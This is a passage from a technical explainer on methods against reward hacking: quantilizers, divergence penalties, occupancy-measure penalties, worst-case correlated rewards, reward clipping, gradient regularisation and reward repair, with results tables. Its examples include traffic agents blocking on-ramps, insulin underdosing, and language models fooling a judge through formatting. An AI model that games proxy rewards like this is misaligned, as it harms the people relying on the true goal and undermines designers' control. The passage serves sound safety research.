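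Sampling from the top 1 per cent of the reference's outputs makes no output more than 100 times as likely. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how harmful each output is and no assumption about tails. A disaster that the reference causes once in a million runs happens at most once in 10,000, whereas a KL limit of log 100, or 4.61 nats, would let an agent cause it 38 per cent of the time. The loss in proxy reward is modest if the reward is normally distributed, since the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.03 for the best policy at 4.61 nats. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no output more than n times as likely.

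The cap has to apply to whole plans, because increases in probability at each step multiply. An agent that chooses from the better half of its options at each of ten steps can make some sequence 1,024 times as likely as it is under the reference. The guarantee is also relative to the reference the designer uses, even if that reference is inaccurate. If a learned imitation wrongly gives a disastrous action a probability of one in 1,000, the 1 per cent quantilizer can take it one time in ten. The pessimistic imitator would fix this too, as long as the true policy remains among its plausible hypotheses.

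Total variation distance is the weakest of these measures. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises expected utility within a total variation limit, any action it takes more often than the reference does is optimal for that utility. Moving 1 per cent of the probability uses up the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the agent moves it to whatever scores highest. If near-optimal actions are dangerous, even a perfectly trustworthy reference doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues consider KL safer because it at least rules out actions that the reference never takes.

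### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

When a task has many steps, the designer also has to decide which probabilities to compare. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that controls a simulated diabetic patient's insulin. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

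A simplified version shows how the changes accumulate. Suppose the reference's doses are normally distributed with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new policy lowers the mean to 0.99. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose. After 1,000 doses the patient has received 10 units less on average, about three times the standard deviation of the reference's total.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time the policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Their action penalty is an average over steps, though, and a limit on total KL would reflect the change in insulin, since 1,000 doses add up to 5 nats.

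For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two approaches are the same if the whole answer counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as designers train models on multi-turn conversations or on tasks that involve tools.

### Correlated proxies

Their main theorem concerns proxies that work well for ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if U and G have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But an agent that controls some of the cars and maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

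Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a policy optimised for such a proxy getting less true reward than the reference. Theorem 5.1 limits when this can happen:

(gain in G)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

Here σ_G and σ_U are standard deviations under the reference, and χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The policy must not visit any state–action pair that the reference never visits.

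The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz again. If U and G are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, the difference U − rG has variance 1 − r². Its average can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and any further rise in the average of U has to come from G.

This suggests maximising

E[U] − σ_U √(1 − r²) √χ².

Copying the reference makes the bound zero, so the best policy for this objective can't have lower true utility than the reference. A higher correlation allows a weaker penalty.

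The objective does very well in the earlier example with ordinary answers (90 per cent), good answers (9.99 per cent) and an exploit (0.01 per cent). The correlation is 0.926, and the best policy gives the good answer 99.6 per cent of the time and the exploit 0.4 per cent, for an average true utility of 0.96. With a KL penalty, no value of β raises that average above 0.55.

But the designer has to know r. A batch of 1,000 sampled answers will probably contain no exploit, so the proxy will match true utility on every answer. The measured correlation is then 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero. With no penalty, the agent always uses the exploit, and true utility falls to −10.

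Following the theorem may also mean leaving the policy unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy improves both U and G, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

### Results in five environments

The occupancy measure has no simple formula in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and they subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

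They tested this in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, language-model training and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
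|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered. In the tomato grid, most of the improvement came from using chi-squared. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

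These figures use the best penalty weight for each method from a sweep. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify that weight only because they knew the true reward. They report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a designer who can't measure the true reward.

Moving a KL penalty to occupancy measures doesn't remove its weakness against heavy tails. In response to the proposal, Kwa and colleagues point out that their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution, including one over states. The weakness remains only if the agent can reach the high-reward states often enough.

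### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption in a different way. Their agent maximises its expected reward under the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. This resembles the imagined opponent behind the KL penalty, with a different set of allowed rewards. If U has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, the worst case has an exact formula, and the agent maximises

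r E[U] − √(1 − r²) √( χ² − E[U]² ).

The new term E[U]² is the part of the chi-squared divergence that the gain in proxy reward accounts for. A loss of true reward that doesn't appear in the proxy reward can come only from the remainder, so the new bound is tighter. In the three-answer example, one policy has a true utility of 0.96. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees it at least 0.74, and the new bound guarantees 0.96. The new bound is exact here because the true utility happens to be the worst function consistent with the correlation.

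The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low in states that the reference never visits, so the guarantee again excludes such states. A smaller r makes the agent more cautious. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method also finds the weights under which the agent would score lowest, and a designer can inspect them.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method across their environments. This is partly to be expected, because their method optimises the worst case directly. They also find that the method depends heavily on accurate estimates of the occupancy measure.

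### Clipping the reward

A designer can instead keep the KL penalty and clip the reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping the t⁻³ reward at 10 affects one in 1,000 of the reference's outputs and lowers their average reward from 1.5 to 1.495. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats from the reference can then gain at most 0.31 units of clipped reward, instead of 15.

In the stock-trading example, though, clipping can reward trades that lose a lot of money on average. Suppose a designer clips the trader's profits and losses at $1 million. A trade with a 60 per cent chance of gaining $1 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $1 billion has an expected clipped reward of $200,000, but an expected loss of about $399 million.

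Capping only the gains would avoid this failure. The KL penalty would still have a well-defined best policy, because only very high rewards can prevent one from existing, and the agent would still have a reason to avoid ruin. However, the agent would undervalue a real opportunity worth more than the cap.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't compare the policy with a reference at all. They maximise

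J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and γ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, so it steers training toward flatter regions.

The argument for doing this assumes that true reward changes gradually between similar outputs. If the proxy gives two very similar outputs very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one. Under further assumptions, Ackermann and colleagues show that a flat maximum makes such pairs less likely. They also prove that the proxy's minimum excess error in predicting human comparisons increases with the frequency of such pairs.

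The proof uses continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose from a list of tokens. It also doesn't exclude regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. If a policy gave only wrong answers that the checker passed, its reward would always be 1, so its gradient would be zero.

In one set of experiments, gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty on several language-model tasks. Models trained on human preferences with gradient regularisation won more comparisons judged by a GPT model. In mathematics with rule-based rewards, gradient regularisation kept the model from focusing too much on the required format.

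They also trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, with a larger language model as judge. The judge had the correct answers but could still give a wrong one a high score because of its formatting. The true reward stayed high with gradient regularisation, but without it, the true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it penalises or limits | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost |
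|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Squared relative changes in probability | Limits changes in average reward and utility | Finite variance under the reference | Restricts useful but rare outputs too |
| Rényi, order ρ | High powers of probability ratios | Limits average proxy reward | A suitable moment is finite | May drop low-scoring outputs entirely |
| Quantilizer | Largest probability ratio | Multiplies any expected cost by at most a fixed factor | The reference's expected cost is small | Has to rank whole plans |
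| Total variation | Total probability moved | Limits the change in any event's probability | Bounded harm | Favours only reward-optimal actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | Changes in states and actions visited | True utility at least matches the reference | Known correlation r | Needs a network to estimate the divergence |
| Worst correlated reward | Possible loss over all rewards with correlation r | Same, with a tighter bound | Same | Same, and sensitive to estimation errors |
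| Clipping with a KL limit | Extreme rewards | Limits average clipped reward | Differences beyond the clip don't matter | Can hide ruinous losses |
| Gradient regularisation | Steep changes in expected reward | None for language models | Errors lie at sharp peaks | Extra gradient calculation at each update |

### Repairing the proxy

Except for clipping, which can remove extreme errors, the methods in the table leave the proxy's errors in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct these errors with human comparisons. They train an agent on the proxy, then ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A network learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the process repeats with the corrected reward.

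The training loss favours small, targeted corrections. When the proxy already ranks two runs correctly, the loss discourages any change. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also doesn't need a high-performing reference, since the reference serves as a contrast rather than a limit. But the agent has to produce the bad behaviour before anyone can compare it with something better, so the method suits simulations more than settings where a single failure would be catastrophic.
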